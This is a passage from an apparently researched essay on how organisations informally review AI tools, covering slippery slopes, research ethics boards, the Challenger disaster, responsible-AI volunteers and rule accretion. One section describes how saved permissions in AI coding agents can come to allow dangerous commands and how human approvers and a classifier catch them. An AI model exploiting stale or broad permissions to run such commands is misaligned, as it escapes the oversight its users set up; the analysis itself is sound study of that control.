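The IT manager answers the sales team himself. He sees that the request is for another internal meeting, confirms that the company has enough licences and writes "same as design". The request about client calls goes to a colleague on the help desk, who finds both approvals in old tickets and sees no reason to bother the manager again. Nobody checks the clients' contracts, some of which forbid the consultancy to share project details with other companies.

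By the time a department asks for automatic recording, the supplier has changed its terms. The IT manager had said yes partly because the supplier deleted recordings after 30 days, so one of his reasons no longer holds. Nobody has to ask permission for the change, so nothing prompts him to review his decision.

The last request never reaches IT, because a new personnel adviser instead asks the colleague at the next desk whether she may record a disciplinary meeting. He tells her that the company transcribes its meetings. When the employee being disciplined objects, she replies that everyone else accepts it and that he is being difficult. Neither of them has seen the email that the practice came from, but if her colleagues think her criticism is justified, the practice is a rule by Hart's test.

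Five things changed after the first approval: what people discussed, who was present, how recording started, how long the supplier kept the recordings, and how freely a participant could refuse. Staff sensibly checked licences, old tickets and calendars, but nobody reviewed any of these changes.

A slightly longer email could have prevented much of this. The manager might have written, "Yes for the design team's planning meeting, as long as all six of you agree and the supplier still deletes after 30 days. Ask me again if clients join." The help desk would then have had a reason to stop at the client calls. Even with that email, nobody would have noticed the new terms unless someone had the job of rereading them.

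In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), an article on slippery slopes, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman explain why each step can look reasonable. They imagine cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for an action and 0 the clearest case against it. Decision-makers treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. They easily approve a case at 0.95. A case at 0.90 is similar, so they approve that too, and then one at 0.85. After 17 steps of 0.05, they approve a case at 0.10, which is close to the clearest case for refusal.

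Each case can resemble the one before it while the newest has little in common with the first, so it is a mistake to assume that similarity carries over from one link to the next. To notice this, somebody has to compare the newest case with the first as well as with the previous one, and Rizzo and Whitman point out that this takes effort. At the consultancy, anyone could see the difference between six colleagues planning their week and one employee facing dismissal, but the colleague who answered the personnel adviser had never heard of the planning meeting.

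Real requests differ in several ways at once, and a reviewer who considers each one on its merits won't be led step by step from one approval to the next. Rizzo and Whitman also describe how lawyers resist slippery slopes by drawing clear lines, even arbitrary ones. A ban on recording anyone from outside the company would have stopped the third request, but it would not have protected the employee in the disciplinary meeting.

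### Local precedents on research ethics boards

The best direct evidence that reviewers decide by comparing cases comes from the institutional review boards that approve research on people. When the sociologist Laura Stark asked to observe and record boards for a year, the first six declined. She told Inside Higher Ed that she had approached them out of the blue. She then interviewed a national sample of board chairs and went back to the ones who had seemed keen to help, and three boards let her in. In *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (2012), she describes observing their meetings, recording most of them, and interviewing most of the members.

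The federal regulations use broad terms such as "risk" and "benefit", but board members rarely spent their meetings working out what these meant for each study. They compared the study with others they had already decided, according to a summary of a talk by Stark in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*. Stark calls the results "local precedents". In *Victims in Our Own Minds*, Stark (2007) defines them as "short-hand rules based on previous cases" that help a board stay consistent over time, even if it disagrees with other boards.

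A local precedent can begin with one person. In *Behind Closed Doors*, Stark (2011) found that board members spotted new problems in somewhat idiosyncratic ways, then drew on the expertise in the room to find remedies. They supported their opinions with facts, personal experience or professional experience, the last of which tended to persuade the others most. Members often arrived at a meeting with serious disagreements but almost always voted unanimously in the end. One psychologist's worry about a consent form could therefore become the whole board's position, and later the way it handled similar forms.

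Some decisions rested on facts that wouldn't carry over to the next case. One researcher needed a board to stretch the rules so that she could recruit suitable participants. A psychologist on the board urged his colleagues to let her do it, partly because he knew her to be "very conscientious". That may have been a sound judgement about her, but another researcher who cited her study as a precedent would benefit from a reputation they hadn't earned.

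Boards with different histories can reach different decisions about the same study. Stark gave 18 boards a hypothetical study of whether employers' treatment of former convicts depended on race, and their responses varied widely. According to a post by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, 31 boards reviewed a real genetic study and rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it a quick review, and 24 sent it to the full board.

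Researchers who survey boards tend to blame uneven resources for such differences and expect more staff and better training to make decisions more consistent. Stark accepts that resources play a part but thinks local precedents do too. A board that once had trouble with payments to prisoners may examine payments closely for years, while a board without that experience barely notices them. Her observations make this a convincing account of how members think, but the comparison of 18 boards can't show how much of the variation comes from precedents, because the boards also differed in their staff, their members and probably their lawyers.

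Most boards rely on their members to remember precedents. *Managing What You Can't Measure* describes boards as having little access to their own earlier decisions. Stark argues that boards whose members stay for many years become set in their ways and look for a narrower range of problems, while boards with high turnover forget what they decided and treat similar studies differently. An organisation with one informal AI reviewer could easily have both problems, first as his answers become fixed over the years and then as his earlier decisions are forgotten when he changes jobs.

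Stark would keep local precedents, but she described three ways to reduce their drawbacks. One board can review all the studies in a large research network, so that every site shares its precedents. Reviewers from the researcher's own field can judge unfamiliar methods, which makes a misleading comparison less likely. Boards can also keep searchable records of their decisions. Sunnybrook, a hospital in Toronto, built such a "decision bank", which its staff describe in *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making*. The University of Otago in New Zealand houses a public archive.

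Stark describes the three boards she observed as among the better ones she had come across and unusually open to criticism. They also had a mandate, federal regulations, regular meetings and minutes, all of which informal reviewers lack. If people with all of that still decide mainly by recalling earlier cases, an analyst with only his old emails probably does too. Nobody has yet checked this by observing AI reviewers at work for a year.

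### Normalisation of deviance

Reviewers can also keep approving the same thing while it gets worse. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. People normalise deviance when they come to accept something as routine that they would once have treated as a departure from their standards.

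The joints in the shuttle's booster rockets were sealed with rubber rings called O-rings, which the designers had expected hot gas never to damage. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, concluded that a ring could still seal the joint with worse damage, and accepted the risk. The next flights came home safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When engineers found more damage after later flights, they compared it with damage they had already accepted.

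Vaughan found that the engineers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. They ran tests and calculations and reported each problem through the official reviews. But each time they accepted a problem, they changed the baseline for the next decision. The evening before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, argued that the weather was too cold for the rings. By then they had to show why this flight was more dangerous than all those they and NASA had approved.

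The sociologist Charles Perrow disagreed with this account. In an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, his book on disasters in complex systems, he argued that Vaughan had substituted culture for power as the explanation. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, and their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. On Perrow's reading, the engineers hadn't come to see the danger as normal, but people under schedule pressure had the authority to ignore them.

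Both accounts fit part of the record. Vaughan explains well how the damage became acceptable over the years before the launch, and Perrow better explains the final evening. Hindsight is also a problem. After a disaster, investigators can trace the accepted anomalies that led to it, but engineers also accept many anomalies that never hurt anyone, and those get far less attention. Vaughan tried to guard against this by reconstructing what the engineers knew at each point, but a single case can't show how often normalised problems end badly.

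The disagreement matters for AI tools because the two explanations call for different remedies. The consultancy's help desk may have approved client calls because of the old tickets, or because the head of projects wanted an answer by Friday. Better records would help in the first case, but in the second the help desk would need the authority to say no.

Offices also learn less from experience than NASA did. NASA's engineers recovered the boosters after almost every flight and could examine the rings, but nobody at the consultancy compares transcripts with what people said or checks who else has read them. The IT manager may mistake a year without complaints for proof that the tool is safe.

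### Saved permissions in AI coding agents

Software now saves some precedents automatically. A coding agent is a program in which an AI model writes code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. In 2025, its prompt for a command typically let the user allow the command once, allow it and not be asked again, or refuse and give the agent other instructions.

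According to Anthropic's documentation at the time, answering "don't ask again" for a command was permanent in that project, while the equivalent answer for file edits lasted until the end of the session. Users could also list allowed commands in a settings file and share it with their team. A new programmer who copied the project would then start with permissions somebody else had granted, perhaps months earlier and for reasons nobody had written down.

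The wording of a saved permission determines what it allows, much as the word "meetings" did at the consultancy. Programmers, for example, use Git to track versions of their code. The command "git status" only lists what has changed, so allowing it is harmless. A permission for every command that begins with "git" would also allow commands that delete unsaved work or overwrite the team's shared history.

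A saved permission can also remain in force after the facts behind it change. Suppose a user permanently allows the command that runs a project's tests. The permission refers to the command by name, but the command's instructions are in a separate file. If somebody later edits that file so that the tests also delete a database, the permission still applies.

Users approve almost every request, even without saving a rule. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts and suggests that reviewing them can become habitual. Its engineers call this approval fatigue. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most prompts concern safe, routine commands. If 97 of every 100 commands were harmless, a user who read each one carefully would also approve 97%.

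According to Anthropic results relayed by the software company Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block, caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with people no longer reading the prompts. But even at the start the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses. Some of them may not have recognised the danger.

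Anthropic published the figures to support a change in its product. Since August 2026, a classifier has made most of these decisions by default for users on its individual and team plans. The company has a commercial interest in the change, since it reports that business users of this "auto mode" complete about 25% more code changes. Users now give one standing approval to a procedure instead of approving many actions one by one.

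The same users are much choosier about plans, the outlines the agent can propose before it starts work. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of these. They may reject a plan because they dislike its design rather than because they see a danger, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of care. Still, the contrast suggests that people pay more attention when the agent asks about the work as a whole. The percentages probably don't apply to an IT manager who gets three requests a week, since he has time to read each one.

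### Whether approvals travel further than refusals

No study seems to have tracked approvals and refusals of AI tools through an organisation to see which spread further. There are reasons to think approvals do, but this is an inference.

Approvals are easier to see than refusals. Colleagues see a transcript arrive after a meeting, ask how to get the tool and learn that IT agreed to it, while a team that IT turned down has nothing to show. People who want a tool also have a reason to look for earlier approvals and attach them to their request, but no reason to attach a refusal. The researchers who complain to ethics boards do the same when they point to a similar study that got through more easily.

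Claude Code's permission prompt in 2025 had a similar imbalance. A user could make an approval permanent with one keystroke, but a refusal applied only to that one action. To forbid something permanently, the user had to open the settings and write a rule. Such a rule overrode any saved permission, but most people probably never wrote one.

Refusals can spread too. An employee who hears that IT refused one chatbot may tell her colleagues that "we're not allowed to use AI", which covers far more than IT considered. Rizzo and Whitman's chain of similar cases can also start with refusals and lead reviewers to refuse something they would have approved without hesitation had it come first.

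A mistaken refusal may also be harder to discover than a mistaken approval. People sometimes find an approved tool's faults by using it, but they don't learn that a refused tool would have worked well if they never try it. A researcher could count how often people cite earlier approvals and refusals in an organisation's old tickets, but the count would leave out everyone who heard about a refusal and never opened a ticket.

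## The people who end up reviewing AI

When the insurer's recruiter forwarded the analyst's email to her friend in claims, she passed on both a precedent and the name of someone who answers questions about AI. After three departments had written to him, colleagues thought of him as the person who handles AI tools, although his job description still didn't mention them.

### How someone becomes the person to ask

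Some people become informal reviewers because their jobs already include reviewing requests, like the IT and privacy staff who receive AI requests along with everything else. Others know a lot about AI, or seem to. Some volunteer because a problem worries them, and some once gave a helpful answer to a question. Often more than one of these reasons applies. The analyst was first asked a question because he worked in IT security, and people came back with more because he had answered it.

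The best figures on volunteers date from late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). All of them worked on responsible AI, the usual name for efforts to make AI systems fair, safe and open to scrutiny. Eleven volunteered their time for this work outside their official job, and 14 worked on it alone. One recalled colleagues asking "Whose job is this?" when they raised the subject.

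The other 15 had official roles, and seven of them had moved from other jobs in the same organisation: four from project management, two from research and one from law. Seven people are too few to support a general claim, but knowing how to coordinate colleagues may matter as much as technical expertise. The researchers looked for people who already did this work and asked them to recommend others, so we can't use the 11 volunteers to estimate how common volunteering is among employees in general.

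Some people also start reviewing AI by chance. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Some of the early studies describe developers who came across a possible bias by accident, or who began checking for unfairness after a chat at the water cooler.

No study seems to have tracked how someone goes from answering one question about AI to being known as the reviewer, but a simple model shows how it could happen. Suppose two equally capable analysts have each answered one question about AI. Each person with a new question picks an earlier asker at random and goes to the analyst who helped that person. After ten more questions, every split between the two analysts is equally likely, from 10–0 to 0–10. In six of the 11 possible splits, one analyst has answered at least eight of the ten,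 so there is a 55% chance that one of them has become the main reviewer. If people had chosen between the analysts by tossing a coin each time, the chance would have been 11%.

Real colleagues also notice who replies quickly and who says yes. But the model shows that one person can end up with most of the questions without being any better at answering them.

### What reviewers can do without authority

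Two older studies describe what it was like to promote responsible AI inside technology companies without the power to insist on it. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people they called "ethics owners", at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California, and did fieldwork at industry events and meetings. Two of the 17 were outspoken employees with no supervisory duties. The others were team leaders or senior staff whose jobs included some responsibility for ethics. This gave them a partial mandate, but they still had to negotiate for the power to approve a project.

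For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Most interviewees worked, or had worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The researchers also included four people who worked in machine learning without that focus, to learn how they saw ethics workers. They invited more than 150 people, but many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. People with the most serious disputes may have been especially restricted in what they could say.

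Getting colleagues to follow advice takes diplomacy. Kate (Ali and colleagues changed the names) rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team, and told them she was there to help make a better product. Dave found out who had the most influence in a team before he presented his results. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked managers to imagine that ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had found out about a problem. One interviewee collected screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to senior colleagues.

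A good argument may still fail. James, an intern at a large technology company, had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing some of the activity on it. He never saw evidence that strong. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

Reviewers can delay a project only if somebody has to wait for them. A research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that if a review is just a roadblock, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". Sam, another of Ali's interviewees, found product teams friendly to her suggestions until the teams ran short of time before a launch.

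The next step is to escalate the problem to somebody more senior, which works if that person wants to help. Morgan, a former engineer who had worked on ethics, said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to defend the team when it got in the way of a launch. Sam thought it was risky to argue loudly for slowing down.

These reviewers also had no way to make colleagues show them a system or share information about it. Siva, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each team had its own standards. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team told Rakova and colleagues that they had ethical concerns, but that more senior people made the decisions and didn't welcome scrutiny.

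Money was a similar obstacle. A reviewer who thought a team had trained its model on bad data might want the team to collect a new dataset. But product managers controlled the time and budget, so reviewers had to persuade them to pay for the work from their own projects' budgets.

When Rakova and colleagues presented early findings at a workshop, they divided the audience into 13 groups to discuss what would help. Several groups recommended letting people at many levels veto AI systems, regardless of other considerations. The audience had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so its support for a veto isn't surprising, but a veto would provide the power that the interviewees most obviously lacked.

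Most of the people in these studies worked at companies that build AI. The insurer's analyst has even less influence, because he can't walk over to the engineers and ask them to change the model. He can ask the supplier, which may not reply.

### What has changed since the early studies

More companies now have specialised responsible AI roles, where they once relied on individual advocates. But more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. This figure counts studies, not companies, and because it combines several years, it can't show whether the problem is shrinking.

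Giving people a formal governance role doesn't guarantee that their colleagues will listen to them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had a governance team. The team had written templates, workflows and training material. In the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One developer said she would use the templates only if somebody made them mandatory, and another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The study covered one organisation, and the researchers saw little of the informal conversations between meetings, where staff may have spoken differently.

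A more recent example, *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), includes four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. One manages the rules for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and reports to the company's leaders. Another judges how serious the reported failures are. Unlike the analyst, both know which questions they are responsible for. But a duty to classify failures does not necessarily come with the power to stop a release.

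*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) found that people working on AI against human trafficking still run into the older difficulty. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or govern such systems between October 2025 and February 2026. One was building a prototype to assess the risk of forced labour at sea and wanted to spend time with its future users. The fellowship funding the work provided neither the resources nor a mandate for this, and the developer lost motivation. This person was designing a tool rather than reviewing one, but an informal reviewer could easily be held back by the same lack of resources and mandate.

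### Volunteers on review boards

Some organisations staff their AI review committees with volunteers. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) contacted 35 people who work with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. Eight of the 17 worked in industry and three each in government, universities and nonprofits. The researchers chose people likely to have practical experience of responsible AI and found some of them at a conference on fairness in algorithms.

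Eight of the 17 said that their organisation had a review board, a committee that examines proposed AI systems. Five boards relied on volunteers, while three drew their members from staff whose jobs required them to take part. Three of the eight had no power to decide anything, and all three of those were volunteer boards:

| How members joined | Board can decide | Board can only advise |
|---|---|---|
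| Volunteered | 2 | 3 |
| Required by their job | 3 | 0 |

Eight boards are too few to show that organisations don't give real power to volunteers. Three boards picked at random from the eight would all be volunteer boards about 18% of the time, so chance could produce the same pattern. The sectors also differ. Both finance boards had required members and the power to decide, and banks had been reviewing their models since long before the current interest in AI. The two volunteer boards with power were both in health care, where one decided by majority vote and the other had to be unanimous.

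One of the advisory boards, also in health care, reviewed systems only when developers asked, so a developer who expected criticism could avoid it by not asking. At another organisation, volunteers were slow to contribute because their main jobs came first. Two interviewees, however, reported having more volunteers than they needed.

These volunteers have more of a mandate than the insurer's analyst. Their organisation created the board and told it what to look at, so a member can at least say why she is asking questions. Members of an advisory board still lack authority, and they also lack means if nobody has adjusted their workload.

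### Who is in charge when nobody has been put in charge

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), the American activist Jo Freeman wrote about women's liberation groups that had rejected leaders and formal rules. She argued that every group has a structure. People differ in their talents, backgrounds and free time, so any group that meets for long enough will divide influence among its members in some way. Refusing to adopt formal rules only makes that structure informal.

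In the groups Freeman knew, influence usually went to members who were friends. They talked between meetings, listened to one another more attentively and consulted one another before the group decided anything. Other members often didn't know how a decision had been made, which made it hard to challenge. Freeman objected that the group had no way to hold these friends to account: "Their power was not given to them; it cannot be taken away." She didn't think they were conspirators, or that they necessarily behaved badly.

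Cathy Levine, who was also in the movement, disagreed with Freeman in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose magazine, 1974). She defended small, leaderless groups as a deliberate political strategy and argued that Freeman had misrepresented them. Her defence has less force in a company, where informal review usually develops because nobody planned anything else.

The analyst's position is closest to that of the movement's "stars" in Freeman's account. The movement had refused to choose a spokesperson, so journalists picked women who had attracted public attention. These women usually said that they represented nobody, but the press treated them as spokeswomen anyway, and the movement couldn't dismiss them because it had never appointed them. The insurer's staff likewise needed somebody to say yes or no, so they settled on the analyst, and they can't vote him out either.

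The interviews on AI support what Freeman wrote about personal networks. Several people told Rakova et al. that their seniority led coworkers to take their concerns seriously, and that information about responsible AI spread through personal relationships. The ethics workers in Ali et al.'s study spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so the amount of scrutiny a product received could depend on who was building it.

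Her argument fits less well in other respects. Freeman's insiders ran their groups, whereas most of Ali's interviewees had to win over product managers, whose power came from their official jobs. An informal reviewer has power if colleagues treat a reply as permission, as they do at the insurer, but not much if they feel free to ignore the advice.

In principle, a company can also remove its informal reviewers. The analyst's manager could tell him to stop answering questions about AI, but she may not know that he answers them, and she would have to find somebody else to do it. Companies sometimes disrupt this work unintentionally. James's team had three bosses during his three-month internship, and such reorganisations broke up relationships that ethics workers had spent a long time building.

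Freeman accepted that unstructured groups occasionally work well when the task is narrow and specific, the group is small and its members are alike, they communicate constantly, and more than one person can do each job. A five-person design studio choosing an image generator might meet all of these conditions. The insurer meets none of them, because the questions range from recruitment to claims, the people asking work in different departments and rarely talk to one another, and only one man answers.

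### Depending on one person

Freeman also warned that a task one person holds for too long comes to look like that person's "property". Others stop learning how to do it, and the group struggles to take it back.

Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed worked at organisations where one person had official authority to approve algorithms. The main advantages were speed and clear responsibility. Interviewees also said that the person may be overworked, know too narrow a range of subjects or have a conflict of interest, that decisions may depend on their personality, and that the process suffers when they leave. An informal reviewer lacks the official authority but has the same weaknesses, and probably has no deputy.

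Some of Rakova's interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, within about a year of the interviews. A few had described stress connected with the work, although the study doesn't establish that anyone left because of it. Dave quit a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that if something went wrong around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to blow the whistle without protection.

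An interviewee in the anti-trafficking study described tools that organisations stopped maintaining after the staff behind them left. Another tool survived after its developers moved to a different institution, because a partner organisation took responsibility for it. If the insurer's analyst left, nobody would have a reason to take over his questions, since officially there would be nothing to hand over. Colleagues might keep writing to his old address and eventually treat the lack of a reply as approval.

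Overload is harder to notice than a departure. Suppose the analyst has two hours a week for requests and each takes half an hour, so he can answer four. If six arrive each week, 20 will be waiting after ten weeks, which is five weeks' work. He can stop the backlog growing by spending only 20 minutes on each request. Colleagues would still get their answers, and only he would know that he no longer reads what the supplier's terms say about keeping data. The larger boards in Hadley's study, with 12 or more members, could give reviews to subcommittees of three or four people.

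Reviewing can also hurt an employee's pay and promotion prospects, because it can count for little in annual assessments and a reviewer who prevents a problem has little to show for it. Rakova and colleagues report that volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. At nearly all the meetings of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, people discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual reviews. One of Hadley's interviewees said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs, since they looked unproductive on measures of code or efficiency.

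The reviewer may even have to judge a project that belongs to the person who sets their pay. If the insurer's chief information officer wants an AI tool, the analyst would review a request from the head of his own department. He could say no, but he would have to consider how that might affect his next pay rise. None of these interview studies measured whether reviewers are more lenient with their bosses, but Dave said that the people who had to tell a team to cancel a launch were often too junior to make such decisions. Many participants in Ali's study thought the personal risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were also often the most committed to the work.

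### What informal reviewers may do better

Informal reviewers may hear about problems before an official would. In several cases Rakova and colleagues describe, a company set up a full-time responsible AI team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed. These companies had no office to notice the problem, so without the volunteers the models might have gone into use unexamined.

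Even where a company has an official review, it can come late. Ali's interviewees said teams often consulted them only after training a model, when changes were expensive and everybody was anxious about the launch date. Consultations at the design stage went better. A reviewer who works alongside a team can hear about an idea while it is still easy to change, and colleagues may tell a friend about a doubt they wouldn't put on a form. But nobody appears to have compared how quickly informal reviewers and appointed offices learn of the same kinds of problem.

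People close to the work also know how it is done in practice. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tested a way of using that knowledge at an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was also the start-up's AI governance officer. He drew 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act and asked the development team to describe what they already did about each and suggest what else they could do. The researchers argue that a governance officer working alone would have lacked the team's practical knowledge of its workflows. The team found that its work already met some of the requirements and that meeting others would help it build a better product.

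Developers at the same workshop favoured requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and tended to see requirements that let others verify the work as box-ticking. An informal reviewer from the developers' own team might well agree and skip the records an outsider would need.

Informal reviewers also hear about problems mainly from the people around them. If the insurer's transcription tool garbles strong accents, the recruiter may mention it to the analyst in the canteen, but a candidate who is turned down because of a bad transcript doesn't know the analyst exists.

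## Why rules are added one at a time and seldom removed

Informal reviewers usually deal with problems one at a time, and the quickest response is often a new rule. Suppose that in March the insurer's transcription tool emails an interview summary to the wrong candidate. The head of recruitment now requires a second person to check the address on every summary. In May the supplier fixes the fault, but nobody at the insurer connects the repair with the second check, so recruiters are still checking addresses twice in December.

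Other people add rules too. A candidate complains that nobody warned him about the recording, so a company lawyer adds a sentence to the interview invitation. A manager quotes a garbled transcript in a rejection letter, so the personnel department forbids quoting transcripts at all. Recruiters now have four rules for one tool, including the analyst's condition about health information. Four people made them, each for a good reason, and none has seen the whole list.

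Hardly anyone notices the time the second check takes. If it takes five minutes and the insurer holds 600 interviews a year, that adds up to 50 hours, or two and a half hours for each of 20 recruiters, which is too little for anyone to complain about.

A recruiter who suggests dropping the check also takes a risk. If another summary goes astray, her colleagues will remember that dropping the check was her idea. If nothing happens, she will have saved everybody a few minutes, but nobody will thank her. The head of recruitment took no such risk when she added the rule, because she was visibly dealing with a problem.

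It may not even be clear who can drop a rule. The head of recruitment can withdraw her own, if she remembers why she made it. No authorised body adopted the rule about health information, so none can repeal it, and it will end only if people stop following it. In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton advised reformers not to remove a fence across a road until they knew why somebody had put it there. That is sensible advice, but people who follow it may keep a rule indefinitely if nobody wrote down the reason for it.

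### Four kinds of gradual change

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguished four ways in which rules change gradually, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010). Each has a counterpart among the AI cases in earlier sections:

| Type of change | What happens | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | People add new rules alongside the old ones | A city attaches an AI review to its existing purchasing process |
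| Drift | The rules stay the same, but their effect changes because circumstances do | A supplier adds a chatbot to software that its customer approved years ago |
| Conversion | People use an existing rule for a new purpose | Privacy staff use their review of personal data to ask how a supplier trained its model |
| Displacement | People replace old rules with new ones | Anthropic replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier |

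Mahoney and Thelen expected the type of change to depend on whether supporters of the existing rules can block an attack on them, and on how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules. Layering is likely where defenders are strong and the rules leave little room for interpretation. Critics can't remove the old rules or quietly reinterpret them, so they add new ones. Where defenders are equally strong but enforcement is looser, the rules tend to drift. Where defenders are weak, critics can convert a flexible rule to their own purposes or displace a rigid one.

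This fits some of the AI cases well. Anthropic controls its own product, so it could displace one approval procedure with another by changing the default. The insurer's lawyer can't abolish the head of recruitment's second check, but nobody can stop him from adding a sentence to an invitation. Rules accumulate mostly through layering, although drift often follows. The second check, for example, began as a useful precaution and became a waste of time in May, though nobody had changed its wording.

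Mahoney and Thelen developed their theory to explain political institutions, which often change over decades. The theory helps distinguish the four processes in an office, but it doesn't predict how often each occurs there.

### Why organisations put off designing a system

The insurer could have avoided much of this by appointing somebody to oversee AI and write one set of rules, but there are understandable reasons why it didn't.

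When the recruiter sent her first email, the company had one transcription tool and didn't know what staff would want next. A policy written that week would probably have covered recordings in detail and left out everything else. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change how they use it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

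Formally assigning oversight is also a more visible expense than adding rules one at a time. If the insurer gave somebody one day a week to handle AI requests, a fifth of a salary would appear in a department's budget, and a manager would have to defend it. The 50 hours that recruiters spend on the second check don't appear in any budget. The company might well save money by paying for the reviewer, but it would have to count those hours to know.

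Managers' power is another obstacle. The head of recruitment now decides how her department uses its tools. An AI reviewer with real authority could overrule her, so she has a reason to prefer the current arrangement even if she finds it untidy. She may sincerely support better oversight and still oppose every proposal that takes a decision away from her.

The analyst is best placed to propose a change because he knows how many requests arrive. But if he tells his manager that somebody should own AI governance, she may agree and officially assign it to him, quite possibly without giving him more time or authority. If he says nothing, he can still decline a request when he is busy.

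Waiting six months to write a policy can be the right decision, because the organisation may learn which uses matter and write a better one. But nobody at the insurer decided to wait, so nobody set a date to revisit the question. Each new rule also makes a policy seem less urgent, because it deals with the most recent complaint.

### How one university's rules multiplied

People often complain that rules lead to more rules. A new rule leaves gaps and creates awkward exceptions, so somebody writes another rule to deal with them. If this is the main reason rulebooks grow, an organisation should add rules faster as it accumulates more of them.

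Schulz (1998), in *Limits to bureaucratic growth*, tested this with records of rule-making over time at a large American research university. He borrowed methods ecologists use for animal populations, treating each new rule as a birth and asking how the birth rate depended on the number of existing rules. Contrary to the complaint, the university produced new rules more slowly when it already had more of them.

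Schulz's explanation is that people write new rules when they meet situations nobody has prepared for, and existing rules make those situations less common. Once an organisation has a rule for some kind of event, staff handle the next such event by following it. He argued that a growing rulebook therefore also reduces how much the organisation learns, because staff increasingly give programmed responses.

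A rulebook can keep growing even as fewer new rules are written each year. Suppose a university with 100 rules writes ten new ones a year. If it kept adding rules at a steady 10%, it would be writing 20 a year by the time it had 200. Under a pattern like the one Schulz found, it might be writing only five a year by the time it had 150. The total would still rise every year, but more slowly.

The study is evidence against the idea that the number of rules grows mainly because existing rules lead to new ones. It fits accretion better, because accretion adds rules in response to problems, and unfamiliar problems can become scarce. But Schulz counted new rules, so his result doesn't show how often the university abolished a rule or how much longer the existing ones became.

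Schulz later wrote *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000) with James March and Xueguang Zhou, about written rules at Stanford University from 1891 to 1987. The book treats the creation, revision and suspension of rules as separate events. This matters because an organisation can stop writing new rules and still make its old ones steadily more complicated. The personnel department, for instance, might never add a second rule about transcripts but extend the first to cover summaries, then translations, then dictated notes.

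*Weber and legal rule evolution* examined a regional water law over 90 years and found this kind of growth. Most of the expansion came from revisions of existing sections. The causes included court rulings, changes of political party and shocks such as war. But the law ended up shorter than it began, because long periods of gradual expansion alternated with sudden, large cuts. A legislature can make such cuts much more easily than the insurer can, because it has the authority to repeal its own law.

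"Rules breed rules" can also mean that rules from outside an organisation lead it to write more of its own, a meaning Schulz's result doesn't address. *Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) used archives and interviews to examine this process at Gasunie, a Dutch gas transport company subject to both European and national rules. Companies facing new AI laws may be in a similar position, and their rulebooks could keep growing for this reason even if no internal rule ever led to another.

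Nobody seems to have repeated Schulz's analysis for rules about AI. If his explanation is correct, organisations would write many AI rules at first, because almost every request is unfamiliar, and then slow down. The slowdown might not happen if the tools change quickly. If the same supplier starts offering an agent that contacts candidates on its own, a rule about transcripts is little help, and staff again have a problem that no rule covers.

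### Why people overlook removing things

People might keep old rules because removing them is risky, or because nobody thinks of removing them. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) examines the second possibility. It includes data from one organisation, a university whose incoming president had asked for suggestions on how to serve its students and community better. Of 651 suggestions, only 70, or 11%, involved removing an existing rule, practice or programme. According to the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, which includes interviews with the researchers, there were about eight suggestions to add something for each one to remove something.

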